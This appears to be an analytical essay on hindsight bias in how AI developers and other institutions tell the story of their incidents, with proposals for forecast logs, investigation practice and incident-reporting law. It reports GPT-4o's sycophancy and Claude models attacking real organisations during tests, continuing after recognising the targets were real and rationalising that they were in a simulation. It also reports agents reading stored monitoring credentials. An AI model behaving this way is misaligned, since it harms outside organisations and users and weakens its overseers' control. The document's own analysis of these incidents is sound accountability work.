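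Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his posts on X, where he wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and learning from how people use them. He also denied that any of the caution around GPT-2 had rested on a belief in a sudden leap to AGI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

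OpenAI's 2019 posts support Brundage on the reasons for the caution. The company wrote about fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention AGI in February or in its later updates that year. The idea that it was practising has some basis, because in February it wrote that it expected such concerns to grow and hoped its decision would serve as a case study. But a developer can practise for more powerful systems without believing they will appear suddenly.

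Brundage's claim of complete consistency is harder to support. In February OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, not to release any larger version. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, and in August MIT Technology Review reported that the company had "revised its stance". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's August 2019 report on the decision, explains that staged release allows time to analyse risks and benefits between releases.

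By November OpenAI was referring to "our original staged release plan". This is accurate if "original" means May, but a reader who takes it to mean February would credit the company with a plan it had not announced at launch. Staff may have had one privately, and an email from February could show it.

Brundage wrote the February post with six others, so he knew the discussions well but was also defending his own work. He cannot be sure what the other six privately believed about AGI. Their messages from early 2019 would be better evidence than his memory or OpenAI's retelling, but OpenAI has not published them.

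"Outsized" is a judgement that OpenAI made knowing the outcome. In November 2019 it reported no strong evidence of misuse, but also that people found the full model's text convincing and that researchers had shown how extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. The lack of strong evidence of misuse does not prove that waiting was excessive in February, when the company did not yet have these results. Thezvi makes the same point in a blog post, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, conceding that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight". Waiting may even have prevented some misuse, though it could not have kept others from having the technology for long, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

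OpenAI also seems to have reworded its 2025 post. The passage that thezvi quotes has "disproportionate" where the page now has "outsized", and "didn't release" GPT-2 where the page now has "initially didn't release". If he copied it correctly, the new version is more accurate, since OpenAI did eventually release the model. But the page has no notice of a change, so later readers cannot tell that Brundage and others may have been answering a different text. OpenAI handled its February 2019 post better, leaving the original wording in place and adding the May update underneath with its own date.

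### What testers noticed about GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users, and did not mention any warning. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), said that some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had gone ahead because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. It now called this the wrong decision.

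OpenAI made this damaging admission quickly. But it also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and employees later gave reporters a different impression. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, and the reporters place that discussion before the launch.

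Both versions could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. OpenAI's sentence would then be literally correct, but it would lead most readers to think that nobody had named the problem. The employees spoke months after the update had become notorious, so they may have remembered their concerns as clearer than they were. They are less likely to have misremembered that a Slack channel existed. The channel's start date and messages would settle most of the disagreement, but OpenAI holds them. By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT, and outsiders might see these records if a court orders their release.

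OpenAI was not necessarily reckless to overrule the testers, even if they named the problem. To judge that, a reader would need to know how often testers had said a model felt off when it later turned out to be fine. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it could have published what testers thought of each one. If they had complained about all five, their complaint in April was weak evidence of a problem.

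OpenAI employees offered other explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer who blamed a system message (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question). It also quotes the head of the team responsible for the model's behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. OpenAI suggested in its May post that several causes may have combined. These statements are about why the model flattered people, so they do not help establish who noticed it beforehand.

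The strongest foresight claim in this case comes from Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI employee who worked on policy research. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested how an earlier OpenAI model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and her colleagues had also argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, an app whose users were becoming attached to artificial companions.

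If the Times described that debate accurately, Krueger's claim is right about the general danger. The memos cannot show that anyone predicted the April 2025 update, which happened five years later and had its own causes, but they make it harder to present emotional dependence on chatbots as new. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that strange emails from users in March 2025 had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". The particular conversations may have been new, but some of his colleagues had worried about vulnerable users since 2020.

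### Anthropic's account of three break-ins

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments.

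The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI first described the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by July 24. It notified the affected organisations on July 27, although it had reached only two of them when it published.

Anthropic called this a "proactive review" and listed it among the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. The review was proactive in that none of the three organisations had complained, but Anthropic had missed the break-ins for about three months and acknowledged in the same post that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The word "ever" is speculative,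 but Anthropic conceded that monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly, could have exposed the problem sooner.

The security systems of PyPI, a public library of Python software, had already detected part of the activity. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, which removed it automatically after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic's statement that the affected organisations had detected nothing is compatible with this, but a reader could easily conclude from it that nobody had detected anything.

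Anthropic changed its explanation of the break-ins more than its timeline of them. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software and settings around a model, and alignment means getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

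Both explanations can be partly right, since a badly aligned model does more damage in a badly configured test. But the later one puts much more of the blame on the models, and some of the evidence for it was already in the July post. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading its program would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic may have found more evidence after that post, or given these facts more weight. The revision made the company look worse, so self-interest probably doesn't explain it.

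A separate incident also weakened the July explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, discusses a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so that access did not result from a mistaken setting.

In the same post, Anthropic summarised the July incidents as the result of "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". It had earlier described a misunderstanding between two companies and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The summary correctly locates the faulty setting but puts more of the blame on Irregular than the earlier account did. The difference could be the result of ordinary shortening, like the edits that turned the planner's note into a warning about Mill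 Lane.

Press summaries introduced further changes. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training after two incidents reported in late July, one of them the British test. But Anthropic had reported three incidents on July 30, and it dates the institute's report to August 4.

Anthropic also claimed that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what Claude did. It gave no test results, and like the safeguards in OpenAI's similar claim, these would presumably have blocked ordinary hacking exercises too. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task to its pre-release tests. The task is a useful check on whether a model avoids a known mistake, but it will not show whether the audits can detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

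Anthropic's account is easier to assess than most in one respect, because the company disclosed how many test runs it searched. It reported examining 141,006 runs and finding break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. Readers still depend on the search having found every case. In July Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted record, of the PyPI attack, and to withhold the others for the time being to protect the organisations affected. Irregular was conducting its own investigation. METR, the nonprofit that had examined OpenAI's agents, was to have access to all the incident records, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that, after the August 31 post, this review was still only planned.

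### Is there a pattern?

The table sorts the developers' own statements into the five kinds and includes the Hugging Face accounts for comparison. It leaves out claims by former employees and journalists.

| Kind of statement | GPT-2 retelling | GPT-4o update | Anthropic's break-ins | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We predicted it" | No | No | No | No |
| "We warned of it" | No | Partly: testers said the model "felt" off | No | No |
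| "We had identified the risk" | Yes: malicious use | Yes: staff had discussed sycophancy "for a while" | No | Partly: staff had seen early signals |
| "A safeguard not in use would have caught it" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Nobody could have expected it" | No | Not quite: "We can't predict every issue" | Not quite: neither company knew of the faulty setting | Partly: a "rare and unexpected" combination |

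None of the developers claimed to have predicted what happened. Former employees made the boldest claims about the past. Krueger said that harm to users was foreseen, and Brundage said that the GPT-2 release foreshadowed current policy. The companies may have avoided claiming foresight because people would ask why they went ahead. A simpler possible explanation is that they had not predicted these events.

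Both accounts of hacking incidents contain confident claims about safeguards. These claims reassure customers that the products are safer than the models in the tests. Readers would also want to know whether switching the safeguards off had mattered, and the claims answer that question.

Four accounts are too few to show how often AI developers' accounts drift. Three come from OpenAI, and all four are included because they attracted attention, through either a serious failure or a dispute over the account. Accurate accounts of minor incidents rarely make the news. Developers that publish nothing cannot appear in the table, so the comparison can make more open companies look worse than secretive ones.

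No published study appears to have compared a representative set of AI developers' accounts with their internal records. A researcher could start from a public database of incidents, but would have to check the sources of its summaries. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic had given that explanation itself in July, so a study could not treat the entry as independent evidence for checking the company's account.

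### Machine logs and human knowledge

AI developers can reconstruct events in more detail than most older institutions could. Historians of Shell have to work with diagrams that survive in copies made after the oil crisis, and Golden had to ask executives what their strategies had been. Anthropic could read records from April of what its models did and much of the reasoning they wrote out at the time. Those records didn't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic found the three incidents within two days of starting to look.

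A foresight claim concerns what people knew, but the logs of a test mainly record what a model did. A memo in a water company's files proves that at least one person had the thought written in it. The records of Anthropic's tests contained clear statements that the targets were real, but the company says nobody there noticed them before July. Those statements therefore do not show that Anthropic "knew" in April that its models were attacking real companies. It is fair to say that Anthropic could have known, and to ask why nobody was reading the records.

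As at any other company, evidence of what employees knew is in records such as emails, meeting notes and Slack messages. Better logging of models would not settle the argument over GPT-4o, which depends on a Slack channel, or the one over GPT-2, which depends on what a few people thought in early 2019.

Developers also control access to both kinds of record. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve had copies of the critical letters it had sent the bank and could publish them without the managers' consent. When an AI developer tests its own models, often no outside body holds similar records. Irregular may hold part of the evidence about Anthropic's tests, and victims of a break-in have their own server logs, which helped connect OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. This evidence can show what the models did to outside systems, but not which of the developer's employees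 had seen a warning or how they interpreted it.

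## Writing and reviewing an account so that hindsight can be caught

Being aware of hindsight bias does little to prevent it. In some experiments, people showed less bias when they had to explain how events could have gone differently. Institutions can make the bias easier to catch by recording what they expect beforehand and letting outsiders compare that record with the later account.

### Warnings and alternative explanations

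Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, repeated his almanac quiz with 109 volunteers to test whether a warning would help them disregard the answers they had seen. He told one group about the bias, showed them an example, and advised them to consider how the wrong answer might have seemed right. That group showed as much bias as the people who had no warning.

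Warning people about hindsight bias also failed in a legal setting. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should have paid someone to watch a drawbridge that could block a river and cause a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 24% said yes, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had followed and 56% of those who knew about the flood but were told to avoid hindsight bias.

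Making people explain a different outcome has worked better. In a 1977 study, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had people read about scientific experiments. Those who learned the results found them less surprising than people who only imagined the same results, and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. The bias shrank but did not disappear when participants had to explain how the opposite result could have happened, as Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) recount in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a successful 2021 replication with 608 people. That replication covered only the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments, so it supports the existence of the bias rather than the remedy.

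Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, tried a similar remedy on 194 neuropsychologists. Each read a patient's case history and considered three possible diagnoses. Some were told that a particular diagnosis was correct and had to state the probability they would have given each diagnosis without knowing this. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down why each diagnosis might be right. The title overstates the result, since some still showed the bias. Roese and Vohs likewise conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce it.

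These studies may have succeeded where Fischhoff's warning failed because their participants had to produce reasons, while he only advised people to think of some. The number of reasons also matters. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment on the Gurkha war in which people who gave two thoughts about a different outcome judged it more likely, while people who had to give ten judged it less likely. The second group apparently struggled to reach ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was implausible. An investigator should therefore ask for one or two good reasons why the Mill Lane pumping station might have stayed dry, rather than a long list.

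The evidence for this remedy is still thin. Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 students, and found little hindsight bias. They suggest that explaining an alternative outcome may have removed it, but every participant had to explain one, so there was no untreated comparison group. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study of the bias, of which one, with 890 people, succeeded and two failed. The failures are a reason not to expect large effects from any remedy, though they do not overturn the meta-analyses, which cover many other tasks.

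In 1976, Fischhoff advised asking, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?", but admitted he had no evidence that this worked. Heuer, in the chapter that the CIA published, suggested that overseers ask whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the same information. At Mill Lane, an investigator would ask whether a dry summer would have looked just as predictable from the company's file. If so, the file did not point clearly to a flood. The question takes a minute, so it is worth trying even though the evidence that it helps is weak.

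Investigators may also be less biased by hindsight if they see what staff saw at the time. Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment in which some people tried to identify blurred photographs, and others, who had already seen clear versions, estimated how well the first group would do. The second group were less biased when they looked at the same parts of the photographs as the first. An inquiry could apply this by giving investigators the alerts and emails in the order staff received them, though reading a month of emails is a very different task from looking at a photograph.

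### Before an incident

If a forecast was written down, no one has to reconstruct what people expected. In the first of Fischhoff's quiz experiments, people who answered the same questions again soon afterwards usually remembered which answers they had chosen, and learning the correct answers distorted their memories only slightly. He found larger distortions in studies with longer delays. Most inquiries begin weeks or months after the forecasts they examine.

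A useful log entry states the event precisely enough that someone can later decide whether it happened. The water company's entry for Mill Lane might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and author | March 12, flood engineer |
| Event | Water reaches the switchgear at Mill Lane |
| Period | June 1 to September 30 |
| Probability | 20% |
| Reasons for | Low river wall, blocked culvert |
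| Reasons against | Station stayed dry in the last thirty summers |
| Sent to | Head of operations |
| Decision | April 3: postpone the flood wall, because another station is in greater danger |

Staff should be able to add to an entry but not change it, and the system should record the date of each addition. They should also log forecasts about ordinary matters, such as whether a repair will finish on time, because a utility that logged only disasters would wait decades for enough results to learn from. The National Research Council observes that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers tend to judge their own confidence well because they get plenty of good feedback. The council also heard that Canadian intelligence analysts improved significantly after simple training, with little disruption to their work.

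The reasons for a decision need recording because of outcome bias. Henriksen and Kaplan describe an exercise in which managers rated a company's choice between two products that would earn the same profit if they succeeded. The company chose the one with a 60% chance of success over the one with a 50% chance. Its product failed, and a competitor succeeded with the other. The managers knew the odds, but on a scale from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (clearly right), they gave the decision an average of only 4.4. A log would let readers judge the head of operations on what he knew in April, but it would not ensure that they did.

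### After an incident

As soon as something goes wrong, someone should stop emails, chat messages and logs from being deleted automatically and copy them to a place where the people involved cannot alter them. AI developers also have to keep these copies out of their models' reach. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. Nothing in the article suggests the agents tampered with the tool's records, but a future system with the same access might.

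Investigators should then build a timeline from dated documents before they interview anyone. Henriksen and Kaplan illustrate the risk of relying on memory with the case of John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, who testified at the Watergate hearings about conversations that turned out to have been recorded. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared his testimony with the transcripts and found that Dean had described things he thought should have happened, including a warning he had not given. Without the transcripts, his confident account of the warning would have been hard to challenge.

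If investigators leave interviews until later, memories fade in the meantime. They can reduce this problem by asking everyone involved to write down privately, on the first day, what they remember expecting and whom they told. These notes are still recollections, but the timeline and colleagues' versions have not influenced them.

The wording of an interview question can also change the answer. In an experiment that Henriksen and Kaplan describe, people watched films of car accidents and estimated the cars' speed. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave estimates that were on average 9 miles per hour higher than those of people asked about cars that "contacted" each other. An interviewer at the water company should therefore ask "What did you expect in March?" rather than "When did you realise that Mill Lane would flood?"

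The account should separate what people knew before the event from what investigators learned afterwards, and cite a dated document for each statement about prior knowledge. It should identify who knew and whom they told, at least by job title. It should state how many comparable warnings were not followed by an incident. If the institution later finds a mistake, it should date the correction and leave the old wording visible.

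### An overclaiming paragraph, rewritten

Suppose the water company published this paragraph on August 30:

"Mill Lane was a known flood risk. We predicted the flood in March and had plans for a new wall when the storm struck. The sensors we are now installing would have caught the rising water an hour before it reached the switchgear."

A version that follows the rules above would be longer:

"On March 12 our flood engineer wrote to the head of operations that Mill Lane had a 20% chance of flooding this summer. We have found no sign that anyone else read her memo before the storm. She wrote nine similar memos this year about other stations, giving chances from 10% to 30%, and none of those stations flooded. On April 3 the head of operations postponed a flood wall at Mill Lane because he thought another station was in greater danger.

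"After the flood we discovered that a river gauge upstream had been giving low readings since June. We have found no evidence that anyone here knew this before the storm. We are installing water sensors, but we have not tested them on past readings, so we do not know whether they would have given a useful warning."

"Correction, October 9: On August 30 we wrote that we had predicted the flood. Our flood engineer had estimated a 20% chance of it."

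The new version makes the company look less prescient, but it is fairer to the engineer. If her ten estimates averaged about 20%, she should have expected about two floods, and there was one. Ten forecasts are too few to prove she is skilled, but the result gives no reason to think her estimates were poor. A reader of the original paragraph would have thought she had confidently predicted a flood, and might have asked why she did not insist on the wall.

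A communications officer would probably want to cut the new version by half. She could drop the river gauge or move it to an appendix, but if she cut the 20% figure and the nine other memos, the company would be overclaiming again.

### Blameless post-mortems

Many software companies write blameless post-mortems, in which investigators assume that staff acted reasonably on the information they had, and look for faults in systems and procedures rather than for someone to punish. They do this so that staff will speak candidly, since an engineer who fears dismissal for ignoring an alert may not admit that she saw it. Similarly, in American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

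Some organisations hold such discussions even when nothing has gone wrong. According to the National Research Council, teams at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center "pause and learn" when they reach a project milestone. These meetings produce a record of what people expected before the outcome was known, so they are more useful for testing claims of foresight than meetings held after a disaster.

Blameless post-mortems encourage people to admit what they knew by ruling out punishment, but they do little to stop an institution from taking credit for that knowledge by writing "we had identified this risk". Leaving out names to protect staff can make the problem worse, because "the team was aware" might refer to one person or to forty. Using job titles usually solves this, and an outside reviewer can receive the names in confidence. Google's published post-mortem template has a heading for where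 the company got lucky, which would be a good place to admit that a warning came true by chance.

The focus on systems can also encourage untested claims that a safeguard would have caught the problem. Henriksen and Kaplan cite the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who noted that investigators tend to stop looking when they reach a familiar cause with an available cure. A missing safeguard fits this description, particularly if the company has already bought it. An account can be blameless without being vague about decisions. If an executive read a clear warning and went ahead anyway, the account should record this even if nobody recommends punishing him.

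### What an outside reviewer needs

An outside reviewer can test an institution's claims about what it knew only if the review covers the period when people might have known it. METR and Redwood concentrated on the days around the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not establish what OpenAI's staff had understood in May. A review of foresight should start well before the first known warning, and the reviewer should be free to choose an even earlier start date.

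The reviewer should also choose the documents, which should include drafts of the incident account. For an AI developer, the documents should also include the complete list of alerts from the monitoring tool, because the numerical tests depend on the false alarms.

Documents rarely show whether anyone read them, so the reviewer has to interview current and former staff. They are more likely to be frank if their managers are not in the room and the institution has promised in writing not to retaliate.

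The reviewer must be able to publish without the institution's approval. The institution can reasonably ask the reviewer to remove material that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as personal data, but the reviewer should state what kind of material was removed and whether this affects the conclusions.

Outside reviewers know the outcome too. Henriksen and Kaplan suggest withholding it until people have committed to an estimate. The water company could give a hydrologist from another region its March files on Mill Lane and several stations that stayed dry, with the names removed, and ask which seemed most likely to flood. This would be hard to arrange for an incident as famous as the Hugging Face break-in, but easier for minor ones.

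Security is a good reason to delay publishing some details, such as a description of an unrepaired flaw, which could help attackers. Knowing who received a warning and when rarely helps attackers, so security is a weak reason to withhold that information.

Legal risk is harder to dismiss, because forecast logs and candid interviews can become evidence in a lawsuit, and staff who know this may write less. Lawyers sometimes run the investigation so that their communications stay privileged, but then the company may be reluctant to publish the findings for fear of losing the privilege. Having lawyers run the investigation would not protect the March memo, because a document that already existed does not become privileged when a lawyer collects it.

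Under American law, people suing for damages after a transport accident can use the facts that National Transportation Safety Board investigators gathered, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause. A similar rule for AI incidents would give developers less reason to keep reviews secret and would disadvantage victims only slightly, since they could still use the facts.

### What the law requires of AI developers

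Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. As Constantin points out, this duty begins only when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face break-in to an internal research model that it never released. The duty could still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe and the incident met the Act's definition of "serious".

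The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers goes into more detail. Companies that sign it agree to report the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and any related patterns, such as near misses, that they had detected while monitoring the model after release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state's reporting form must cover the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law therefore covers some internal incidents that Article 55 does not. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns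 death, injury and catastrophic harm, so a break-in that injures nobody may not qualify unless, for example, the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours for a report. Short deadlines could help anyone studying drift, because they produce a dated account before the developer has settled on an explanation. But outsiders may have trouble seeing these accounts, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

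None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to disclose what its staff knew before an incident, or to provide evidence of it. The EU code comes closest with its request for information about near misses, but a company could comply without revealing that an employee had predicted the incident in an email. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, which might cover a false claim to have foreseen a disaster. But the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and this might protect an executive whose memory was distorted by hindsight.

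State officials can demand more in a particular case. Constantin reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents some weeks before Alabama's subpoena. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that would make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Outsiders could run their own monitors on these records to test claims about safeguards, but they couldn't use them to find out what employees knew.
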